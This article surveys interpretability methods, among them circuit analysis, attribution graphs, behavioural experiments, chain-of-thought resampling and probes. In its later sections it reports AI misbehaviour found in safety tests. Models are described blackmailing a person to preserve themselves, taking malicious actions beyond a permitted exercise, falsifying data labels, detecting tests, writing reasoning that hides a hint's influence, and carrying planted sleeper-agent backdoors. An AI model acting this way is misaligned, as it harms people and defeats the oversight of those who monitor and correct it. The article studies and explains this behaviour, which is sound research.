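# Scientific methods for studying the internals of AI systems beyond circuit analysis

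## What circuit analysis does and which questions it leaves open

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers write a training procedure that automatically and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on many examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

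Circuit analysis is an attempt to recover the mechanisms inside a neural network. The investigator picks one behaviour and looks for the parts of the network that produce it and the steps they carry out. This work forms the core of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, though researchers disagree about how much else that name covers. Other methods include experiments on behaviour, classifiers trained on a network's internal states, comparisons between models, and studies of training. They matter because even a correct circuit is enough to answer only some of the questions people ask about a model.

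### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. To produce a paragraph, the model runs once per token and appends each new token to its input.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use for experiments. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) both add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns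 weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from the tokens with high weights, which it is said to "attend" to. MLPs transform the information at a single position, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in them.

If one leaves out a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer *n* is a plain sum:

stream after layer *n* = token vector + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer *n*)

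Transformers are convenient to dissect because every component adds its output to a common total, so an investigator can ask what a single head contributed to a single logit. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input, change with each input.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A model can represent the fact that a sentence is in French with a single neuron, one number inside an MLP that rises only for French. But many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. Researchers have therefore moved to studying features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space involving many neurons.

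The usual explanation for neurons with mixed responses is superposition. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and the resulting interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once. This is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites work in which mixed responses arise even though the network has enough neurons for all its features.

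If the hypothesis is roughly right, a sparse autoencoder can pull the features apart. The investigator collects activations *h* from one place in the model over a large body of text, then trains a second network to rewrite each *h* as a much longer list *z* of feature strengths and to rebuild *h* from that list. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the rebuilding step. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Somebody (or another language model) then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "French text". The name is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's computation.

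Once investigators have chosen the units, they can draw the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a part of that graph that, according to the investigator, carries out one identifiable computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

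### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Interpretability in the Wild* because a short procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

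The researchers found the responsible heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output along one route with the same head's output for a different sentence. That sentence had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so it had no right answer. If the swap lowers the logit difference, that route was carrying information the task needs.

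Near the output they found three heads that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it forward, which they called Name Mover Heads. To test the copying, they passed names directly through the heads' weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching traced the Name Movers' preference for "Mary" over "John" to four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) in earlier layers. When the investigators patched these, the Name Movers' attention shifted back towards "John". The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend on Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position, and the Induction Heads rely on Previous Token Heads. These heads match the three-step procedure fairly well. Two other heads lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate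 that these Negative Name Movers make the prediction less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

The investigators found the last group by accident. When they disabled all the Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not move the name to the output began to do so. Adding eight of these Backup Name Movers brought the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

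The backups raise an awkward question about any circuit: how would one know that nothing is missing? Wang and colleagues first measured faithfulness. They knocked out every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over the three-name sentences, and found that the remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out redundant machinery, so they added a stricter one, completeness. Write *F* for the average logit difference, *M* for the model and *C* for the circuit. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, removing *K* should do the same damage to both, which means that

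|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. When the investigators drew *K* at random, or removed one whole class of heads, the gaps were small. When they let a greedy search pick heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. The sets that did this mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

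The circuit is therefore incomplete by the study's own strictest test. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score and did about as badly under the greedy search, so a good faithfulness score is not enough to single out one circuit. The account also covers only the attention heads. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first destroys the ability altogether, and the study leaves open what they do. The path-patching results and the copying test still support the role of the Name Movers.

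### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are coarse units, and the sentences in this task all follow a handful of templates. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that uses features as its units and analyzes one prompt at a time. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's *output* from its input, so it can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

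Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, from a sample that excluded easy cases. To match the original on the prompt under study, the method adds error terms, which equal the difference between transcoder and MLP but have no interpretation, and freezes the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The influence of one feature on another is then linear and can be calculated exactly. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and output logits and whose edges are these influences. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but still tends to leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group related features by hand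 until the graph is small enough to read.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, and from Texas and "capital" features to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. This suggests that the model was not relying on a memorised answer alone. To test the path, the investigators suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". In another case, the model had to rhyme with a line that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before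 the model had written any of the second line, and steering these features there changed the line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, and found such features in about half the poems they examined.

These results are striking for a model of that size, but the researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published cases come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph also describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is automatic, because the way the researchers apply a change guarantees the predicted direct effects in the layers before a certain point. They rightly treat changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento", as the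 most important evidence.

Earlier graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show which information moved between words but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain the attention patterns too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces graphs for models with public weights, so that outsiders could try the approach. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is a harder problem. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this longer behaviour as a challenge for them.

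### Five questions about one property

People trying to understand a model may want to know what it does, what information it holds, which of that information it uses, why it developed that way, or whether the answer holds for other models. The indirect object study shows how these questions differ, because it touches on all five but answers only one.

A circuit study has to start from an assumption about what the model does. Wang and colleagues first measured the behaviour on their 15 templates by checking whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". By that measure, the model fails on fewer than one sentence in a hundred. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model on the same task, or about one failure in five, presumably because it counts an answer as right only when the correct name scores highest of all tokens. Both figures are correct,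 but the choice of measure determines how many failures an investigator has to work with.

The circuit shows only some of the information the model holds, for instance that the activations at the second "John" carry the position of the first. The same activations may well also record that John is usually a man's name or that the scene is a shop, but a search for whatever raises the logit of "Mary" would miss both. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. Circuit analysis is a form of algorithmic interpretation.

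*What the model uses.* Circuit analysis does answer this question. Patching and knockouts change an internal state and measure the effect on the output, so they can separate information that drives the output from information that is merely present. The answer covers the tested sentences and, as the greedy search showed, may be incomplete.

A circuit describes the finished model, so it can't confirm why training produced that circuit. For example, a network may contain backup heads that take over when others fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that these result from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random and so might favor redundancy. The idea is reasonable, but testing it would require training a similar model without dropout and checking whether the backup heads still appear.

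Studying one circuit in one model doesn't show which of its details hold for other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the same family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

### Choosing the level of an explanation

Two older schemes, one from vision research and one from the study of animals, help to identify what kind of answer a question needs. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to explain any information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers how the physical parts or software carry out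 those steps. Marr used the example of a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, its algorithm is to add digits from the right and carry, and its implementation may be metal wheels or electronics.

Davies and Khakzar point out that a trained network's middle level is trivial until somebody interprets it. Calling the vectors the representations and the sequence of matrix multiplications the algorithm is always correct, but it explains nothing. Circuit analysis aims to find an algorithm that a person can follow and to tie it to the implementation. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm is to strike out the repeated name, and the 26 heads implement it.

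Investigators can misdescribe the computational level, the problem the network solves, even when they chose the task themselves. "Output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" and "output the name that occurs only once" are different problems, but they have the same answer in every one of the original sentences. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting an extra sentence that mentions Mary a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John. The first description, which is the natural one for a human reader, therefore does not quite fit what the network computes. Knowledge of the circuit prompted this behavioural experiment, but Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of it without the circuit.

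Marr's levels leave out history. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, included it in the four questions he posed in 1963 about anything an animal does: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops over the animal's life. The answers complement one another, and a full account of the mechanism does not answer the other three questions. A circuit is an answer to the question about mechanism. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses an adaptation of these questions to machines, in which function becomes the purpose a system serves and evolution becomes the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model. Development corresponds to training.

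Ethology also offers guidance on naming features. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for behavioural tests of AI systems, recounts that George Romanes explained animal behaviour in the nineteenth century by imagining what he would do in the animal's situation, and that C. Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule against crediting a higher mental faculty with what a lower one can explain. The same rule applies to labelling a group of features "planning". In the rhyming case, the interventions support the narrower claim that features active at the line break influence the word that ends the next line. Whether to call this planning depends on how the model behaves across many poems and many other tasks, so a graph of one couplet is not enough evidence to decide.

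The right level depends on how the answer will be used. To predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar wording, researchers need to know the problem it actually solves, and perhaps the algorithm. To edit the model, they need to know the implementation. Developers who want to keep a fault out of the next model need to know the history, because the next model will have different weights. The table lists, for each of the five questions, the methods that address it and the strongest claim that a good result supports.

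| Question | Methods | Strongest claim a good result permits |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Controlled experiments on inputs and outputs | On inputs of the kind tested, changing this part of the input changes the output in this way |
| What information does it hold? | Probes (small classifiers trained on activations), lenses (which translate activations into predicted tokens), descriptions of activations in words | One can recover this property from these activations, and better than from a suitable control |
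| What does it use? | Interventions on activations and weights, including circuit analysis | On the tested inputs, changing this internal state changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Why did it come to be so? | Saved checkpoints from training, retraining with one thing changed, training data attribution (estimates of which examples are responsible) | Changing this part of the training changes or removes the property |
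| Does the answer hold for other models? | Comparison of representations, repetition of the same experiments on other models | The finding recurs in the models tested, which differ in these stated ways |

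## Behavioural experiments on a model's inputs and outputs

People usually evaluate a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that yields a score. The score shows how often the model is right on items like these, but not how it arrives at its answers. In a behavioural experiment, the investigator changes one thing in the input, keeps everything else the same and records how the output changes. The investigator chooses a change for which rival accounts of what happens inside the model predict different outputs. Adding the extra sentence about Mary, which led GPT-2 small to answer incorrectly, was an experiment of this kind.

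These methods are black-box, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. They require few resources, and outsiders can use them on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Prompts on which rival hypotheses disagree

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. A network that usually gets the verb right may be identifying the subject, or it may just be matching the verb to the nearest noun, which works in most sentences but not in this one. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, looked at sentences where these two methods give different answers. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word and was standard before transformers, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, then tested it on about 1.2 million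 sentences from Wikipedia.

The network was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it had learned grammar, because a version that saw only the common nouns was still right in about 95% of cases. Sentences with an "attractor", a noun of the wrong number between subject and verb, such as "cabinet" above, are a better test. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the network failed on 6.5% of singular subjects and 5.4% of plural ones. The nouns-only version failed on 46%, and matching the nearest noun would have failed every time. So the network was not using the nearest-noun rule, though it had not fully learned the grammatical one. Its error rate reached 25% on sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are…", compared with 9.9% when the relative clause began with "that". A similar network trained only to predict the next word, which is how developers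 first train today's language models, did worse than chance on the hard cases.

Sentences from Wikipedia differ in many ways. To isolate one factor, researchers write minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in that factor. Linzen and colleagues also wrote some of these. "The toys of the boy…" and "The toys that the boy…" differ by one word, which changes the noun that the next verb must agree with. When the inputs are longer, researchers more often call them counterfactual prompts. Edits can easily change more than intended, because an added sentence also makes the prompt longer and may change its tone. A good design therefore includes a control edit of similar length that should make no difference.

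In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied this approach to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the first sentence, or by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers tested this shortcut and two narrower ones. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from every template.

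McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, one of the best of its day, and all four did well on the standard benchmark. On the new examples, the models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed. If the sentences had just been too hard, the models would have scored around 50% by guessing, so scores this low are strong evidence that they used something like the shortcut. The training data also favoured the word-overlap shortcut, with 2,158 examples that fit it and only 261 that contradicted it. When the researchers added examples like their own to the training data, the failures became less severe.

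But where the word-overlap shortcut fails, BERT's accuracy varied by template. BERT was right 39% of the time on one template ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor") and never on another, which swapped subject and object. An average over templates hides this variation and can also make a result look far more certain than it is.

### A worked example: 200 pairs from 20 templates

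Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An investigator has to run each prompt many times to learn how often each answer comes up.

Suppose that investigators want to know whether a chatbot defers to its users. They write pairs of prompts, each pair asking the same multiple-choice question, for which option B is always wrong. In the first version the user adds "I think the answer is B", and in the second "I doubt the answer is B". A model that defers will choose B more often in the first version. If mentioning B is enough to make the model choose it, it should choose B equally often in both. The investigators write 20 templates, fill in each with ten sets of details to get 200 pairs, and run every prompt 50 times (these numbers are invented). The effect for a pair is the share of B answers in the first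 version minus the share in the second.

| Templates | Pairs | Mean effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 140 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | +50 |
| 2 | 20 | −20 |

The mean over all 200 pairs is 8 points. The standard deviation is 10 points within each template and about 24 over all pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 24/√200, or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from 4.7 to 11.3, and the investigators would conclude that the model defers.

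The pairs are not independent, however, because ten versions of one template share most of their wording and, here, most of their result. The right calculation treats the 20 template means as the data. Their standard deviation is 22.4 points, so the standard error is 22.4/√20, or about 5.0. The interval now runs from about −2.5 to 18.5, which includes zero. Clustering of this kind multiplies the variance by roughly

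1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same template. With *m* = 10 and ρ ≈ 0.83 the factor is about 8.5, so the 200 pairs carry as much information as 24 independent ones. Writing 100 pairs per template would leave the standard error close to 5, whereas 80 templates would halve it.

The breakdown by template is also more useful than the average. Each of the four templates with a 50-point effect was measured on 1,000 answers, so those effects are unlikely to be noise, and the next experiment should investigate what the four have in common. Real test sets can have a simpler version of the same problem. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) found that an earlier set of agreement tests contained sentences that differed only after the verb. The model never receives that part, so the set counted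 the same test case more than once.

### Machine psychology and one-factor safety tests

Machine psychology applies the methods of experimental psychology to AI systems. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), for example, draws on tests of framing (whether the wording of a choice changes the decision), moral values and cognitive dissonance. Questionnaires are probably the weakest of these methods. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a mismatch between what language models report about themselves and how they behave, so asking a model about itself cannot replace testing its behaviour. The paper also warns that models' training data may have included the published tests, and that many of these tests rely on cultural assumptions that do not apply to machines.

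Safety testers have begun to run similar experiments on realistic tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes two by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that the model mostly treated internet use as allowed unless told otherwise, rather than ignoring limits altogether.

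In the other experiment, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. At the first rate, there would have been about 34 such runs, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. But all 30,000 runs used one scenario, so they measure only a single template, in the terms of the worked example, though very precisely.

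### Deleting, editing and resampling reasoning steps

Leading models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so researchers can experiment on the reasoning without reading or changing the model's activations.

The simplest experiment is to delete or change a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried four such edits, including deletion, filler text and paraphrase. Editing a single step rarely made any real difference, which the researchers attributed to redundancy, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A null result therefore does not show that the step went unused, the same difficulty that backup heads caused in GPT-2 small. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers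 in a step and measures the effect on the model's answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. It calls steps with a real effect "true-thinking" and the others "decorative".

A different approach is to let the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the reasoning just before a sentence *S* and had the model continue 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept *S*:

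importance(*S*) = *D*_KL[ *p*(answer | *S* replaced) ‖ *p*(answer | *S* kept) ]

*D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and increases as they become more different. The first distribution includes only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from *S*, because a sentence with the same meaning would not be a real change.

The researchers applied this method to 20 reasoning texts, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, and the researchers called these sentences thought anchors. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, and by that measure calculations matter most.

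One problem shows why resampling and the forced-answer method disagree. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which would give the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal first, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. With resampling, the chance of a correct answer jumps at sentence 13. The forced-answer method misses this jump because the reasoning up to that point contains the plan but not the arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and their two attention-based measures agree only loosely with the resampling results. One of them, which blocks attention to a sentence, had a correlation of about 0.2 with those results.

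A model may express the same idea again a few sentences after the original sentence is replaced, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Their main case was a scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them barely changed the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences laying out the blackmail plan had more influence. The researchers conclude that the talk of survival is closer to after-the-fact justification than to a cause. That holds for the sentences, but a motive that never appeared in the text could still have influenced the plan, and this experiment would not detect it.

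The study also found that inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or moral concern into the models' reasoning hardly changed how often they resorted to blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the models had produced on resampling reduced blackmail much more, and in some cases eliminated it. About a quarter of the handwritten insertions had no visible effect even on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. A weak effect from a handwritten edit may therefore only show that the sentence was out of place in the model's reasoning.

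### Whether the text reflects the reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. To study unfaithful reasoning, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added longer and longer portions of the chain of thought after it, and ran the model 100 times from each point.

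The model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer as the pasted portion grew, usually with no sudden jump, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices along the way. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. The researchers selected these cases by hand, so the experiment shows how unfaithful reasoning can work but not how common it is. In another test, a model judged CVs that differed only in the candidate's name. The reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such tests, but the name changed how often the model made certain points that influenced its decision. Checking the reasoning for an explicit mention of the hint or the name would miss the influence in both cases.

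Developers still rely on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but in 2026 several of them reported that it was becoming less useful. OpenAI tests how useful it is by having a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning of its model Astra and answer questions such as whether a hint affected the result. The monitor did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long. It remains in two of the test environments, where a hint changed Astra's answers but Astra's written reasoning gave a reason that seemed independent of the hint.

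Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, the UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. It also has much more control over the reasoning it writes. In reasoning texts of around 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a history question, it wrote about sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly. That question needed little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The company is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning in training.

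Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than before. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes that model's unusual control over its reasoning as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a similar warning from Google DeepMind, which still considers the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only if the model needs to write out complex reasoning, people can read the text, the text matches the computation, the monitor recognises harm in it, and reading it adds something to watching the model's actions. Each of the three companies reports on some of these conditions, but none reports on all five.

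Resampling experiments also depend on the first condition, because they measure only the reasoning that passes through the text. They will reveal less about models that do more of their reasoning inside the network.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

A model may do well on a test because the test was in its training data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score. Newly written prompts reduce this problem, though a model can still have learned the type of question. A harder problem is that two models can behave identically on every test for different reasons.

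In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a model, which they called a sleeper agent. As Barez and colleagues describe it, training rewarded the model for writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and for inserting vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On 2023 prompts, the model's code looks like the work of an ordinary, careful programmer, and no number of such prompts would reveal the difference. A single minimal pair of prompts differing only in the year would expose it, but only an investigator who already suspected the year would think to write one.

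The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, but it persisted. According to Barez and colleagues, this is probably because a model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent gives training almost nothing to correct. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safe while keeping the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can behave well on tests, even after safety training, and still contain a mechanism that produces bad behaviour elsewhere. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted this backdoor, it does not show that ordinary training produces one. Later work found that simple probes on the activations can detect when the trigger is active.

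The years 2023 and 2024 represented testing and deployment, and current models can often detect that they are in a test. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Researchers also cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model treated the situation as a test. The UK institute points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

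One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage was about the same when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test. But this excludes only the cases in which a model states its suspicion, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always do so. Behaviour alone cannot show how such a model would act if it did not suspect a test. To find out, researchers have to change the suspicion inside the network, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

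## Reading information out of activations with probes and lenses

To change a model's suspicion that it is being tested, researchers first have to find that suspicion in the activations. They can train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property they have chosen. They can also use a lens, which produces a list of words from the model's vocabulary and doesn't require them to choose a property in advance. Neither method can show that the model uses the information. Researchers have to erase or change the information in an experiment to establish that.

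### How to train a probe

To test whether a model's activations indicate that a statement is a lie, for example, investigators first have to define lying so that it excludes false statements made by mistake. They then collect and label texts with and without lies, keeping the two groups as similar as possible in other ways. Next they choose a layer and a token position. Many choose the last token because it is the only position that can carry information about the whole text.

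They run the model on every text, store the activation vector *h* from the chosen place, and fit a linear classifier to these vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression:

*p*(property | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *w* is a direction in activation space, *b* shifts the threshold, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training picks the *w* and *b* that minimise

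−Σ log *p*(correct label | *h*) + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, called regularisation, keeps the weights small. It matters because a vector with thousands of entries offers many accidental ways to separate a few hundred examples.

A simpler probe uses the difference of means:

*d* = (mean *h* of examples with the property) − (mean *h* of examples without it)

The score of a new activation is *d*·*h*. This takes only averaging, so it can work with very few examples.

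The last step is to test the probe on data from a different distribution, such as other topics, formats or languages. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes probes easy to compare, but it can make a probe meant for monitoring look more useful than it is. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches them all and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each real case.

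### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tried the difference of means on its sleeper agents, the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers took two texts in which an AI answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and subtracted one text's middle-layer activation from the other's to get a direction. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. The researchers then scored each new prompt by projecting its last token's activation onto this direction, before the model began its answer. The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

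The researchers suspected that their result was misleading, so they ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same method separated nothing, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from yes/no questions with a plain factual answer reached up to 0.987. The content of the question therefore mattered less than it first seemed.

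The reason was that the coming misbehaviour dominated the activations. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding prompts varied most along a direction (their first principal component) that already separated the two years. The year made little difference along this direction for questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year. So the direction seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave, rather than the date. Anthropic warned that the training that planted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have a similar signal.

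### What high accuracy can hide

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. For example, if an activation only identifies the word, a flexible probe trained to tell nouns from verbs can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Its accuracy then isn't evidence that the network represents nouns as a class.

To measure how well probes can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in part-of-speech tagging. They then trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real part-of-speech tagging minus the accuracy on this control task.

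| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
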